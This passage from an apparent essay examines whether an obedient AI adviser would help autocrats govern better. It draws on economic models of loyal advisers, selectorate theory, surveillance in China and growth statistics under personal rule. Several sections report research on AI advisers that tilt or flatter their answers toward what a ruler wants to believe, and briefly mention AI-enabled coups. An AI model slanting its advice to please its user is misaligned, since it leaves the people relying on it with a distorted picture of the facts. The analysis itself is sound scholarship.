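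A ruler with a reputation for repression always represses a defeated challenger who has none, because his own reputation cannot get any worse. If the challenger wins instead, and the old ruler is unlikely to die soon of natural causes, the challenger represses him, because the old ruler would do the same on returning to power. A ruler who has repressed once can therefore expect to be repressed if he loses power. By Egorov and Sonin's earlier result, he responds by appointing someone less competent and more loyal, which makes him more likely to make a fatal mistake.

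The same country can settle into different equilibria. In one, which is always possible, everyone represses because they expect to be repressed after losing, whatever they have done. In another, winners spare losers, so rulers have less to fear and can risk having able advisers. This second equilibrium is possible under a wider range of conditions if repression is terrible for the loser and does little to prevent new challenges. Egorov and Sonin cite nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once, as evidence that losers can survive and return.

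The theory explains why rulers who start out with brilliant people around them may end up with flatterers. The paper's examples of disastrous decisions include Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. But a bad decision in the model is a failure to take precautions against a challenger, and a war of choice fits that definition only loosely. Rulers may also make worse decisions late in their careers because they are old or have been successful for too long. Egorov and Sonin themselves mention an exception, Francisco Franco, who brought in able technocrats in 1957–59, about two decades into his rule.

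With an obedient AI, a frightened ruler could keep the best adviser available, so fear would no longer lead to incompetence. But better advice would also go together with more repression. In the model, the only drawback of repression for the ruler is the revenge he can expect if he loses. A perfect and loyal adviser reduces his chance of losing to zero, so he no longer has a reason to spare anyone, and repression lets him take fewer precautions.

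### Lies that can only grow

In all these games, an adviser decides afresh each time whether to lie. In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze 2024), advisers have to keep up their earlier lies. A ruler steers the country towards a target, such as a level of grain production, while random shocks such as bad weather keep pushing it away. The advisers see the real gap but report only part of it, and the ruler corrects only that part. If production is 90, the target is 100 and the advisers report 96, he raises production until they report 100. Real production is then only 94.

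The main assumption is that the hidden part never shrinks. An adviser who suddenly became honest would have to report that things had got much worse, and could not say why without admitting his earlier lies. In the model, fairly good control lasts for a few months to a year, followed by years of decline while the ruler believes he is doing a reasonable job. Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, but that is one series from an exceptional period, and other theories could fit it as well. Lies also sometimes collapse, as they did in Ryazan. When Putkaradze lets careful advisers reduce small lies under cover of ordinary fluctuations, the system becomes more stable.

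An obedient AI could correct itself at once, since it would not fear dismissal. But it would still need to work out the truth despite officials who had lied the year before and could not safely stop.

### Why an AI might tilt its advice

Advisers can mislead out of goodwill as well as fear or ambition. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a well-meaning AI advising anyone who asks it for political advice. The listener could be a ruler. The AI knows more than he does about some fact that matters to him. It cares about being accurate and about his perceived welfare, meaning how well off he believes he is. It sends a message, and he decides what to believe.

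These two motives conflict when the truth is unpleasant. Suppose a ruler wants a new tax and asks how a province will react. If the province would riot, an accurate answer makes him feel worse off. An AI that puts some weight on his feelings sacrifices a little accuracy and shifts its answer towards what he would like to believe. A naive listener mistakes this shift for information, and his political preferences begin to distort his view of the facts. Egorov and Sonin find that this can polarise and radicalise people.

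A more sophisticated listener expects the tilt and allows for it. If the AI always reported the risk of riots as ten percentage points too low, he could add ten points and lose no information. But the second motive also makes the AI's messages respond less to the facts. Suppose the province is equally likely to be calm, uneasy or ready to riot, and the AI answers "calm" in the first two cases. A ruler who knows this habit will hear "calm" and infer a 50% chance that the province is uneasy. But no amount of scepticism can tell him which it is, because the AI gives the same answer in both cases. Egorov and Sonin add that greater sophistication can improve a listener's interpretation yet make the communication itself worse.

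Advice is also more informative and less slanted when the listener is already well informed. This puts dictators at a disadvantage, because they almost always end up in an informational vacuum, as Egorov and Sonin observe in *Authoritarian Institutions*. The distortion does most harm when the listener's wishes and prior beliefs point in different directions. It does less harm to a ruler who wants a quick victory and already expects one than to a ruler who wants one but has doubts that might have kept him out of the war.

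### Whether obedience requires flattery

An AI can be obedient without having the second motive. If the ruler wants the truth, the AI need only care about accuracy, and in Egorov and Sonin's model the tilt then disappears. A ruler might prefer such an AI, since a tilted warning about a coup could get him killed.

But obedience does not exclude the second motive either, because "what the ruler wants" is ambiguous. Most people want accurate information and also want to feel that things are going well. A ruler may order his AI to be frank and still be angry when it is. If an obedient AI takes his anger as evidence of what he really wants, it will learn to say what pleases him. He can also end up with such an AI by replacing every version that displeases him. Existing chatbots already tend to please their users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured sycophancy in the advice of an ordinary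 chatbot, although the chats on average brought people with opposite inclinations closer together.

A ruler could at least test an AI adviser. Egorov and Sonin show that one can measure how far an AI's answers respond to the facts, without changing the facts, by varying the preferences and prior beliefs that people state when they ask. The ruler's staff could ask the same question about the province twice, posing first as supporters of the tax and then as opponents. This would be hard to do with a human vizier, who would remember the first conversation. The test works only if the AI cannot tell who is really asking.

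### How other people respond to the machine

Even unbiased advice can lead to worse decisions if the ruler stops finding things out for himself. Suppose he must guess which of three provinces is about to revolt. A full investigation would tell him, but the effort is as bad for him as losing 30% of the value of a correct decision. Without advice, he investigates and is always right. Now suppose an AI adviser names the right province 75% of the time. Investigating would improve his chances by only 25 percentage points, which no longer justifies the effort, so he takes the advice and is wrong a quarter of the time. The effort he saves leaves him better off overall, but the country gets worse decisions.

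*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) examines this problem for listeners who can investigate as much or as little as they like, with costs of a standard type. Advice never makes the final decision worse on average if only two states of the world are possible, but with three it can, because the listener may stop investigating. When the task is only to identify the true state, the smallest example of harm has four states, and the harm occurs because the advice spreads the listener's attention too thinly. An AI that revealed everything would avoid both failures, since nothing would remain to investigate, so the danger is greatest with an adviser that deserves some trust but not complete trust.

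The ruler's ministers will also adapt. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies an adviser who knows that the listener also consults an AI and adjusts his advice to offset its errors. If the right answer is 100 and the AI will estimate 110, the adviser says 90, and a listener who averages the two arrives at 100. In an experiment with 69 people who made forecasts about municipal tasks, a simple policy of this kind reduced the average error but did not eliminate it. Participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess, which the policy did not take into account.

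A dishonest minister could use the same method. If an AI had told Khrushchev that Ryazan produced 60,000 tons of meat and Larionov wanted him to believe 100,000, Larionov could have claimed 140,000, expecting Khrushchev to average the two figures. Khrushchev could have avoided this by trusting only the AI, but then he would have had no human adviser to warn him if somebody had subverted it.

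## Whether a ruler would use the adviser to govern well or to stay in power

Suppose Khrushchev had trusted the AI over Larionov and learned how much meat Ryazan really produced. He would still have had to decide what to do about it, and the best choice for a ruler is often not the best one for his country. An obedient adviser would help him with whichever choice he preferred.

### How many people a ruler has to please

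Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that rulers want above all to stay in office, and that to do so each ruler needs the support of a group called the winning coalition. This group may be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military regime. Its members come from the larger selectorate, which is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler.

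Suppose a country has 1,000 people and a budget of 1,000. The ruler can spend it all on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 2 to each person, or divide it among his W supporters, who then get 1,000/W each. Water is better for the country because it is worth 2,000 in total, while the payments are worth only 1,000. But a ruler with 10 supporters can pay each of them 100, and they would drop him for a rival if he gave them water instead. With 800 supporters, the payments shrink to 1.25 each, so the supporters prefer water. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when there are 500 of them. When there are fewer, they prefer private payments, whoever advises the ruler.

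If an AI adviser found a way to make the same budget buy water worth 4 to everyone, the threshold would fall to 250 supporters, and a ruler with 300 would switch to water. A ruler with 10 supporters would not switch until the water was worth more than 100 to each person, fifty times its original value. Leaders who need more than 500 supporters, as in a democracy, would use every improvement. If AI raised the value of water only from 2 to 3, the democracy would gain 1,000 while the ruler with 10 supporters would change nothing, so the competence penalty would grow.

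A ruler can keep more for himself when the selectorate is large, because a supporter who defects to a challenger is then more likely to be replaced once the challenger takes office. Suppose the challenger pays 10 backers 100 each in the first year, then picks 10 people at random from a selectorate of 500 to receive the same in the second. A defector can expect 100 in the first year and an average of 2 in the second. The ruler can match this by paying each of his 10 supporters 51 a year, which leaves him 490 of an annual budget of 1,000. In a selectorate of 20, a defector could expect 150 over the two years, so the ruler would have to pay each supporter 75 a year and could keep only 250. An AI that was good at politics could work out the least that each supporter would accept.

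AI might also reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs. *AI-enabled coups*, by the research organisation Forethought, warns that leaders could have an AI workforce loyal to them alone. If machines replaced half the police and officials, a ruler who had needed 600 supporters might need only 300, and he would then do better to stop providing water. However, replacing police and officials takes much more than an adviser.

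The theory is incomplete because supporters may also believe in a cause or want clean water for their home villages. In real regimes, it is also hard to tell who belongs to the coalition. The theory predicts little about a ruler who needs no one's support, because his own wishes then determine what he does with the money.

### Bargains that nobody can enforce

Everyone in the example could do better. If the ruler with 10 supporters provided water, the other 990 people could each pay 1 to compensate the supporters. Each supporter would get 99 plus water worth 2, slightly more than the 100 he gets now, and everyone else would be better off by 1. According to the political Coase theorem, people will reach deals like this, whoever holds power, as long as nothing obstructs bargaining. The theorem is named after Ronald Coase, an economist who made a similar argument about private disputes.

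In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2003) separates bad policy due to mistaken beliefs from bad policy that leaders knowingly choose for their own benefit. In theory, the people harmed by the second kind could pay a ruler to change course, but nobody can force a ruler who controls the army and the courts to keep his side of the bargain. If they pay first, he can take the money and keep the policy. If he changes the policy first, they have no reason to pay unless he can tax them, and then nothing stops him from taxing them more than they agreed. An AI adviser would correct mistaken beliefs but not this kind of conflict, which Acemoglu considers more important.

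The same problem can prevent an investment that both sides want. Suppose a farmer could spend 100 on irrigation and harvest an extra 150. The ruler promises to take only 20, leaving her a profit of 30. But once she has dug the channels, he can take all 150. She expects this and does not dig, so neither gains. Both already know that irrigation is profitable, so an adviser would not help them by explaining its benefits.

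*The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory experiment that supports this reasoning. Players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some of them could commit and even if they first had to redistribute political power to make use of that ability. But the rules of a laboratory game can make a commitment binding, while a ruler has to find something outside his own control to do that.

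The ruler might try to make his promise believable by putting the AI in charge of collecting taxes and telling it to refuse any later order to raise them. The promise is worthless unless the AI would still refuse after he changed his mind. But if it would, it no longer obeys him, and he has given up some of his power, much as a king does when he lets a parliament control taxation. He would also have to be unable to switch the AI off or send soldiers to the farm. The farmer would need some way to check all this herself, since a government that wanted to cheat her would describe the AI in the same way.

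A fully obedient AI could make a ruler's promises less credible, because it would carry out orders to break them that human officials might resist. Tax collectors, for example, sometimes refuse to seize a neighbour's harvest, or take so long that the ruler gives up. Private investment tends to be lower under personal rule, though many things besides broken promises could explain that.

### When development is dangerous

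Some rulers turn down investments that would make them richer because new technology can weaken their hold on power, as Acemoglu and James Robinson explain in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). It can, for instance, create rich merchants or bring workers together in cities. Francis I of Austria is said to have rejected a railway because it might bring revolution into the country.

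Suppose a railway would raise a ruler's income from 100 to 130 but lower his chance of staying in office from 90% to 60%. His expected income would fall from 90 to 78, so he blocks it. If another ruler has only a 50% chance of staying in office and the railway lowers it to 45%, his expected income rises from 50 to 58.5, so he builds it. A ruler whom nobody can remove also builds it, because he gets 130 instead of 100 at no risk. Blocking the railway is therefore most attractive to rulers who are fairly secure but could still lose power.

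An adviser that made a ruler perfectly safe would remove this reason for holding his country back. One that only made him safer could create the reason, if he previously had too little to lose for holding the country back to be worthwhile. Better information can also hurt the country, because a ruler who would have built the railway without realising that it threatened his power might cancel it after reading an accurate forecast. But the AI might also find a route or a system of permits that made the railway less dangerous to him.

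### Facial recognition in China

Some technologies, unlike Francis's railway, make a ruler safer. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They collected records of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and combined them with almost three million government purchasing contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

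Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using unrest predicted from local weather. On days with protests elsewhere in China, the weather helped determine whether people protested locally too. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. But it splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, so the simpler estimate of about 0.2 is probably safer to use.

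The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. In weather that usually led to unrest, places where the police had already bought more AI saw less of it. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced it by half. Cameras alone did not reduce it. AI purchases by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better-run local governments. The estimate is still imprecise, since two of its four versions pass only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance. Police forces also did not receive the software at random, so other differences between places could explain some of the result.

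The firms benefited too. Within two years of its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers such as shops. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

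Survival and innovation rose together because the technology met two conditions that Beraja and colleagues identify. It made the regime stronger, and the regime's demand for it led to new products that other people could use. Police contracts bring firms money and can also give them access to enormous amounts of data. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. A firm can use what it learns from such data in software for shops, and the police still have the data.

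Something similar could happen with an AI adviser. A ruler might buy it to detect plots and then find that it could also plan harvests at little extra expense. The country could benefit even if he were not public-spirited. But the study measured software output and contains no evidence that anyone got better clinics or cleaner water. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions. They also do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation.

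Preventing protests may even make a ruler less well informed. Beraja and colleagues mention research suggesting that news of local unrest helps the central government find out what local officials are hiding. Police who use AI to prevent protests would deprive the government of that news.

They also suggest a partial solution to the problem of broken promises. A government that keeps needing new AI has a reason not to rob the companies that make it. This would protect the companies, but not the farmer with her irrigation channels. If AI systems learned to build their own successors, the government might no longer need the companies.

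### A ruler with a long horizon

The economist Mancur Olson gave a more general reason why a selfish ruler might govern well. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because another will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles in one place and monopolises theft there does better by taking only part of what people produce, so that they keep producing. He may also pay for roads and policing, because he gets a share of the extra output they make possible.

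How far he goes depends on that share. If he takes half of all income, he gains from spending 1 on roads only if it raises output by more than 2, so he will reject a project that returns 1.5 even though the country would gain from it. It also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a farm is worth 100 and pays him 5 a year in tax. If he expects to rule for 30 years, he can collect 150 by leaving it alone, but if he expects to last only five, he would collect 25 and does better to seize it.

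AI advice could help if it made the ruler expect a longer reign, and his promise to the farmer would then be easier to believe. It could also find projects with higher returns. But he would still turn down projects that return 1.5, however long he expected to rule and however well he understood them. Olson's argument also assumes that the ruler's income comes from his subjects' work. If machines produced most of that income, his subjects' prosperity would matter much less to him, and he might need other reasons to care about them.

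### Would a secure ruler become generous?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd 2026) that most rulers would have reasons to govern well. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and powerful people are only modestly worse than average. In his view, past rulers did terrible things mainly because they were afraid, greedy or misinformed. A ruler whom an obedient superintelligence kept safe and rich would not need to exploit anyone, and could easily make his subjects wealthy. Over decades, honest advice and criticism would also improve the ruler's values.

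Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, though he stresses his uncertainty. He does not recommend giving one person this power. He would prefer not to build such an AI yet, but thinks letting many people have one would be even more dangerous, because someone would use it to make new weapons.

Vladimir Slepnev disagrees with Herd in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (Herd and Slepnev 2026). He argues that subjects have usually fared worse the less power they had. His main example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. He adds that rulers who don't need people's labour may still mistreat them, as the early United States mistreated Native Americans without needing their labour. If several such rulers compete, he argues, those who spend the least on ordinary people will tend to win.

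Leopold's rule cannot settle the argument. Herd attributes his cruelty to the rubber trade, which an AI-enriched ruler would not need. Bueno de Mesquita has used him to illustrate selectorate theory, because he needed broad support in Belgium and very little in the Congo. All three explanations fit. Telling them apart would require a ruler with total power and no use for anyone's labour, and no such ruler has existed.

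Herd's other historical evidence is thin. He discusses Russian serfdom, but says his knowledge of it comes entirely from asking two AI models. He also uses Ryazan as an example of incompetence that a loyal superintelligence would prevent. He describes the regional chief as promising to triple production, although the pressure for that target came from above.

The two also disagree about whether the ruler would listen. Herd says that a superintelligence would probably flatter the ruler only if asked to, and that the ruler would remember having asked. Slepnev expects the ruler to want a yes-man from the start, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government. Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders attract flatterers, often persist with bad decisions, and may well tell the AI to flatter them. This is a large concession, because Herd expects the ruler to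 improve by hearing honest criticism.

Herd is more convincing about wealth. If AI raised the budget in the first example from 1,000 to a million and clean water still cost 1,000, even a ruler who cared only slightly about his subjects might spend a thousandth of his budget on it. Slepnev replies that competition can use up any amount of money. But a thousandth would rarely decide a war, so his reply works better for rulers who would have to give up a large part of their budget. He also points out that rich societies tolerate homelessness they could easily prevent, which suggests that people do not always help even when they would give up little.

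An adviser alone would not make a ruler as secure as the one Herd describes, who has no challengers left to repress. He would still have hostile neighbours and officers to keep happy, and the officers' contracts would still compete with clinics for the same money. Partial security could be the worst case for his subjects. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a perfect adviser removes the ruler's fear of revenge while challengers keep appearing, so he has more reason to repress them.

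## Cross-country statistics on how much autocracy costs and why

Theory gives many reasons why a selfish or frightened ruler would govern badly, but not how much poorer this makes his country. Economists have tried to estimate that from decades of national income figures. Their estimates help show how much an AI adviser could achieve, since it cannot remove more of a competence penalty than exists.

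### Following the same countries over time

Comparing rich democracies with poor autocracies would be misleading, because countries also differ in geography, history and much else. Comparing a country before and after it democratises can also mislead, because regimes often change during a slump and some of the growth that follows is recovery.

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, try to avoid both problems. In words, their equation is:

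income this year = effect of democracy + effect of income in each of the last four years + a constant for the country + a constant for the year + everything else

Income is measured as the logarithm of GDP per person, so the effects are approximately percentages. Each country's constant controls for its fixed traits, such as climate. Each year's constant controls for shocks that hit every country, such as a worldwide recession. The four earlier years of income control for the slump.

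Including past income also means that a small effect builds up. With this coding of democracy, moving to autocracy lowers GDP by about 0.8% in the first year. If 96% of any gap carries over to the next year, the gap would be 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.8, or about 1.6%, in the second year, and would keep growing ever more slowly towards 0.8/0.04, or 20%. This calculation simplifies the equation by using income from only one earlier year, but it shows how 0.8% can be consistent with the main result of Acemoglu and colleagues, that democratisation raises GDP per person by about 20% in the long run.

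They got similar results when they used regional waves of democratisation to predict which countries would change. A wave that starts in neighbouring countries is less likely to be a response to a country's own economy. But in Eberhardt's *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, dropping a few observations changed the results noticeably. When he let the effect differ between countries, he still found a long-run benefit, but only about half as large.

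The method assumes that, once past income is accounted for, nothing else that affects this year's income is connected with the change of regime. A coup by officers who expect a civil war could violate this assumption, because the war would reduce income and the equation would count that loss as an effect of the new regime.

### The penalty under personal rule

These estimates put all autocracies in one category. Blattman and colleagues applied the same method to the years 1960 to 2010 but added a second variable for personalist autocracies. On simple averages, democracies grew by 2.4% a year, institutionalised autocracies by 2.31% and personalist autocracies by 1.37%, which suggests why the distinction matters.

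They first repeated the simpler comparison using eight ways of classifying countries as autocratic. Five showed a statistically significant penalty (one that chance alone would rarely produce) of 0.5% to 0.8% of GDP in the first year. The other three showed almost none. They then combined several of these classifications with six measures of personalism, in seven pairings. The table gives the estimated percentage difference in GDP per person from a democracy in the first year. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

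| What the measure of personalism captures | Institutionalised autocracy | Personalist autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's hold on offices and freedom from party and army | +0.03 | −0.96* |
| The same, with another classification of autocracies | −0.05 | −1.15* |
| Number of bodies able to veto a policy | −0.04 | −0.90* |
| Regime's overall type, such as personalist or military | +0.39 | −0.24 |
| Ruler's relations with security forces, party and army | 0.00 | +0.12 |
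| Formal constraints on the chief executive | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Concentration of power in the executive, especially in law | −0.20 | +0.03 |

The penalty is statistically significant in three of the seven pairings, and is close to 1% in each. Two of those three use the same measure of personalism. The estimate for institutionalised autocracies is not significant in any pairing, which supports Blattman and colleagues' conclusion that any penalty falls on personalist regimes.

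That does not prove that institutionalised autocracies do as well as democracies. In the first pairing, the standard error implies a 95% range from a loss of about 0.6% to a gain of about 0.7%, which does not rule out a moderate penalty. In the same data, countries moved between democracy and institutionalised autocracy only 26 times in total, counting both directions. They moved between democracy and personalist autocracy 90 times, but only 34 of these moves were towards autocracy.

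The results are less consistent with other income data. With some later versions of the World Bank's figures, personalist regimes also do significantly worse than institutionalised ones on the fourth measure. But on the last measure, they do significantly better in three of the seven alternative data series. Anyone who thinks the last measure captures personal rule best has little reason to believe that personalist regimes suffer a penalty.

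Two checks matter more for the arguments about AI. In the first, Blattman and colleagues left out planned economies, including the Soviet republics and China during their planning periods. The three significant estimates each rose slightly but stayed close to 1%. So the measured penalty does not come mainly from central planning, the problem Hayek described. An AI that made planning work would help a country like Khrushchev's Soviet Union, but it would not by itself remove most of this penalty.

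The second check separated personalism from the harshness of the regime. Blattman and colleagues allowed for the difference between fully autocratic regimes and hybrid ones, which mix democratic and autocratic features, and the personalist penalty still appeared with the measures that had shown it before. The check matters because *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) finds that hybrid regimes have about 20% lower GDP per person, so the personalist penalty could have been a penalty for being hybrid.

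### Growth that happened only on paper

All these calculations depend on governments' own figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with the light that satellites recorded at night. If economies produce more light as they grow, a given increase in light should accompany roughly the same increase in GDP everywhere. In autocracies it accompanied a larger increase in reported GDP, even after he allowed for other differences between countries. He concludes that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, a government reports true growth of 2% as 2.7%.

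Applying this correction to the simple averages above lowers growth from 2.31% to about 1.7% in institutionalised autocracies and from 1.37% to about 1% in personalist ones. That puts them 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points below democracies. The calculation is rough because Martinez's estimate covers 1992 to 2013 and averages over all autocracies. But it suggests that institutionalised autocracies may appear to grow as fast as democracies partly because they overstate their growth.

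The difference between the two kinds of autocracy is harder to explain by misreported GDP. Blattman and colleagues ran a similar test with night lights and found no consistent sign that personalist regimes understate their GDP. Understating it could have made a penalty appear where none exists.

False figures don't necessarily mean that the ruler is misinformed. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says that the exaggeration is mostly in public investment and government consumption. Governments leave trade figures alone because other countries can check them. This pattern could arise because a ruler who knows the truth is deceiving foreigners, or because officials are deceiving the ruler about roads they never built. The night-lights data don't show which is happening, and an AI adviser would help only where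 officials are deceiving the ruler.

### How much individual rulers matter

Averages over many countries can hide large differences between rulers. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, used data from more than 180 states, with some data going back to 1789, and found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, over both short and long periods. Single-party regimes grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies, which is consistent with the personalist penalty.

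An autocrat's ability should matter more than that of a prime minister who answers to a parliament, because he makes the decisions alone. Autocracies' results should therefore vary widely, and good advice could help the worst rulers most. But an autocrat's motives would matter more too. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) uses countries' results between 1960 and 2019 to infer how much their governments cared about the long term. Democracies scored higher on average. This points towards incentive failures, although a well-meaning government that made bad mistakes might also score poorly, because the measure is based on results.

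Some autocrats have a reputation for producing growth. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, tested whether that reputation is deserved, using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. If 1,000 rulers had no effect on growth, a statistical test with a 5% false positive rate would still identify about 25 as good for growth and 25 as bad, purely by luck. Rizio and Skali found about as many successful autocrats as chance would produce, but significantly more unsuccessful ones than chance would explain.

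They also compared growth just before each ruler took power with growth over the next five or ten years. Growth stayed much the same under the successful autocrats, so most of them seem to have inherited it, but it fell under the unsuccessful ones.

This asymmetry is encouraging for AI advisers, because they would mostly have to prevent damage, and spotting a disastrous plan is probably easier than devising an excellent one. But much of the damage had nothing to do with ignorance. Rizio and Skali's main example is Mobutu, under whom average income in Zaire fell by at least half. In 1977, his relatives took $71 million from the national bank for their own use.

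Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, doubt that growth figures can show how good a ruler is. They borrowed a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher with one excellent class may have been lucky, so researchers move her rating part of the way back towards the average. They move it further if she has taught fewer pupils or if her pupils' scores fluctuate more.

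In its simplest form, which leaves out lasting differences between countries, the share of a ruler's growth record that one should credit to him is:

q² / (q² + n²/T)

Here q is the standard deviation of rulers' true effects on yearly growth, n is the standard deviation of year-to-year changes in growth that have other causes, and T is the number of years the ruler was in office. If q is 1 point and n is 5 points, a ruler with five years in office should get 1/(1 + 25/5), or one sixth, of the credit. If his country grew 3 points faster than expected, the best guess is that he contributed half a point.

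In their full calculation, Easterly and Pennings also adjust for commodity prices, regional booms and each country's usual growth. They find that only an eighth to a quarter of a ruler's higher growth record is due to the ruler. A few autocrats, including Seretse Khama in Botswana and Chun Doo-hwan in South Korea, still look good across different data sets, but most rankings change with the data.

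The comparison between regimes depends on the data and the statistical method. With one version of the Penn World Tables, a standard source of income data, the effects of autocrats and democratic leaders on growth both vary by about 1 percentage point a year. With a later version, the figure is 1.5 points for autocrats and still 1 for democratic leaders, but a different statistical method makes the effect of autocrats almost disappear. Easterly and Pennings also credit the ruler with everything his ministers and central bankers did, so these figures probably exaggerate the ruler's own influence.

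These statistics give a second way to estimate an adviser's possible value. If the adviser made a typical autocrat better than about five in six of his peers, growth would rise by one standard deviation, which is 1.5 points at most and perhaps close to nothing. Even this assumes that good rulers do better entirely because of better information and judgment. A ruler would also struggle to tell whether the adviser was helping, because a few years of higher growth are as weak evidence of the adviser's quality as they are of his own.

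### Looking for bad advice in the data

To find out why personalist autocracies grow more slowly, Blattman and colleagues applied their method to other outcomes, such as investment and school enrolment. The results depend on which measure of personalism they use.

With the measure based on the ruler's hold on offices, private investment is about 5% lower than in democracies in the first year, while public investment shows no clear difference. The chance of riots in a given year is 9 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 25%. With the measure based on vetoes, private investment is unaffected, but secondary enrolment is 2.7% lower than in institutionalised autocracies in the first year, and child mortality is 0.2% higher. Civil war is 2.8 percentage points more likely, compared with an average of 4%. The outcomes tested do not include wars against other countries, where bad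 advice may do some of its worst damage.

None of these outcomes directly measures what a ruler knew or how well his advisers reasoned, so researchers can only infer how much bad advice contributed to them. Private investment may be low because nobody can make the ruler keep his promises to investors, and schools may be poor because he spends first on a small group of supporters. Both explanations would apply even to a perfectly informed ruler. But investors may also hold back because policy is erratic, and schools may be poor because officials hide which villages lack teachers, so better advice could improve these outcomes too.

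Bad decisions probably show up more clearly in productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of capital and labour, than in investment. A steel mill that nobody needs counts as investment but adds little output. Productivity is lower in personalist autocracies than in institutionalised ones on both measures of personalism, which is the best sign in the study that bad decisions matter. But productivity is roughly the same in personalist autocracies as in democracies, so it does little to explain why personalist regimes fall behind democracies.

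In a conference paper on personalism, Bizzarro argues that personalist leaders switch between bad short-term policies, and he predicts more economic crises, fewer reforms and worse economic management. Blattman and colleagues found no robust difference in inflation crises, openness to trade or market reforms. Economists have given governments plenty of advice on these subjects, and if ignorance were the main problem, one might expect personalist rulers to do clearly worse. The lack of a difference is only weak evidence against bad advice as the explanation, because a ruler can keep prices stable and still waste money on useless dams.

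The result on reforms also conflicts with what Acemoglu and colleagues say about democracy. The working-paper version of their study lists economic reform among the ways democracy raises income, alongside investment, schooling, better public services and less unrest. In MIT Technology Review's *Democracy dividend*, Acemoglu explains that many reforms that help growth remove favours that autocrats have granted to their cronies. An autocrat would already know who his cronies were without an AI adviser. The published article puts less weight on reform and attributes the gains mainly to capital, schooling and health.

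Knutsen's results are some evidence against the view that incentives explain everything. Selectorate theory implies that autocracies with larger support coalitions should grow faster, but Knutsen found no positive relationship between growth and either coalition size or legislative constraints on the ruler. Coalition size and legislative constraints are hard to measure, so this does not refute the theory. He also reports that in his earlier work, capable state administrations were associated with faster growth, much more strongly in autocracies than in democracies. That gives some support to the idea that AI advisers could help autocracies, but he attributes the association to rule-following agencies that limit the ruler's discretion, whereas an obedient AI would do whatever the ruler wanted.

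### How much better advice could recover

Nobody has measured how much of the penalty comes from bad advice, so we can only calculate what different shares would imply. If personal rule lowers growth by one percentage point a year, a country without this penalty would be 64% richer after fifty years than one with it (1.01^50 ≈ 1.64). If an AI adviser recovered half a point, the country would be 28% richer after fifty years than it would have been without the adviser.

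This calculation assumes that the penalty slows growth indefinitely. In the equation that includes past income, the loss levels off instead. If the loss grew to 25 times its first-year size, as in the earlier example, a first-year loss of 0.96% would approach a little over 20% in the long run. Recovering half the penalty would then raise income by about 13%. Blattman and colleagues estimated both versions, and the data do not show which is right.

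| Share of the penalty that advice recovers | Income gain after 50 years if the penalty slows growth every year | Long-run income gain if the loss levels off |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 13% | 6% |
| Half | 28% | 13% |
| All | 64% | 27% |

The last row is the upper limit if the penalty is one point and advice does no more than remove it. But the size of the penalty is uncertain. In the version where it slows growth every year, the estimate from the first pairing is 0.98 points, with a 95% range from about 0.3 to 1.6. Recovering half of the penalty would then be worth between 8% and 50% after fifty years. In the pairings that show no penalty, there is no loss for advice to recover.

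An adviser would probably remove less than half of the penalty if the ruler kept his old priorities, because the clearest differences are in private investment, public services and unrest, and each has a plausible cause other than bad advice. But removing even a quarter of the penalty would noticeably raise people's incomes. An adviser might also make the country richer in other ways, such as by finding new technologies or better crops, though a democracy could benefit from an adviser in the same way.

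If AI advice added half a percentage point to annual growth in both kinds of country, both would be 28% richer after fifty years than without it, and the democracy would still be 64% richer than if it had grown at the autocracy's rate. If the democracy gained only a quarter of a point, because it had fewer mistakes to correct, the 64% would shrink to about 45%.

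## What monitoring and planning technology has done inside autocracies

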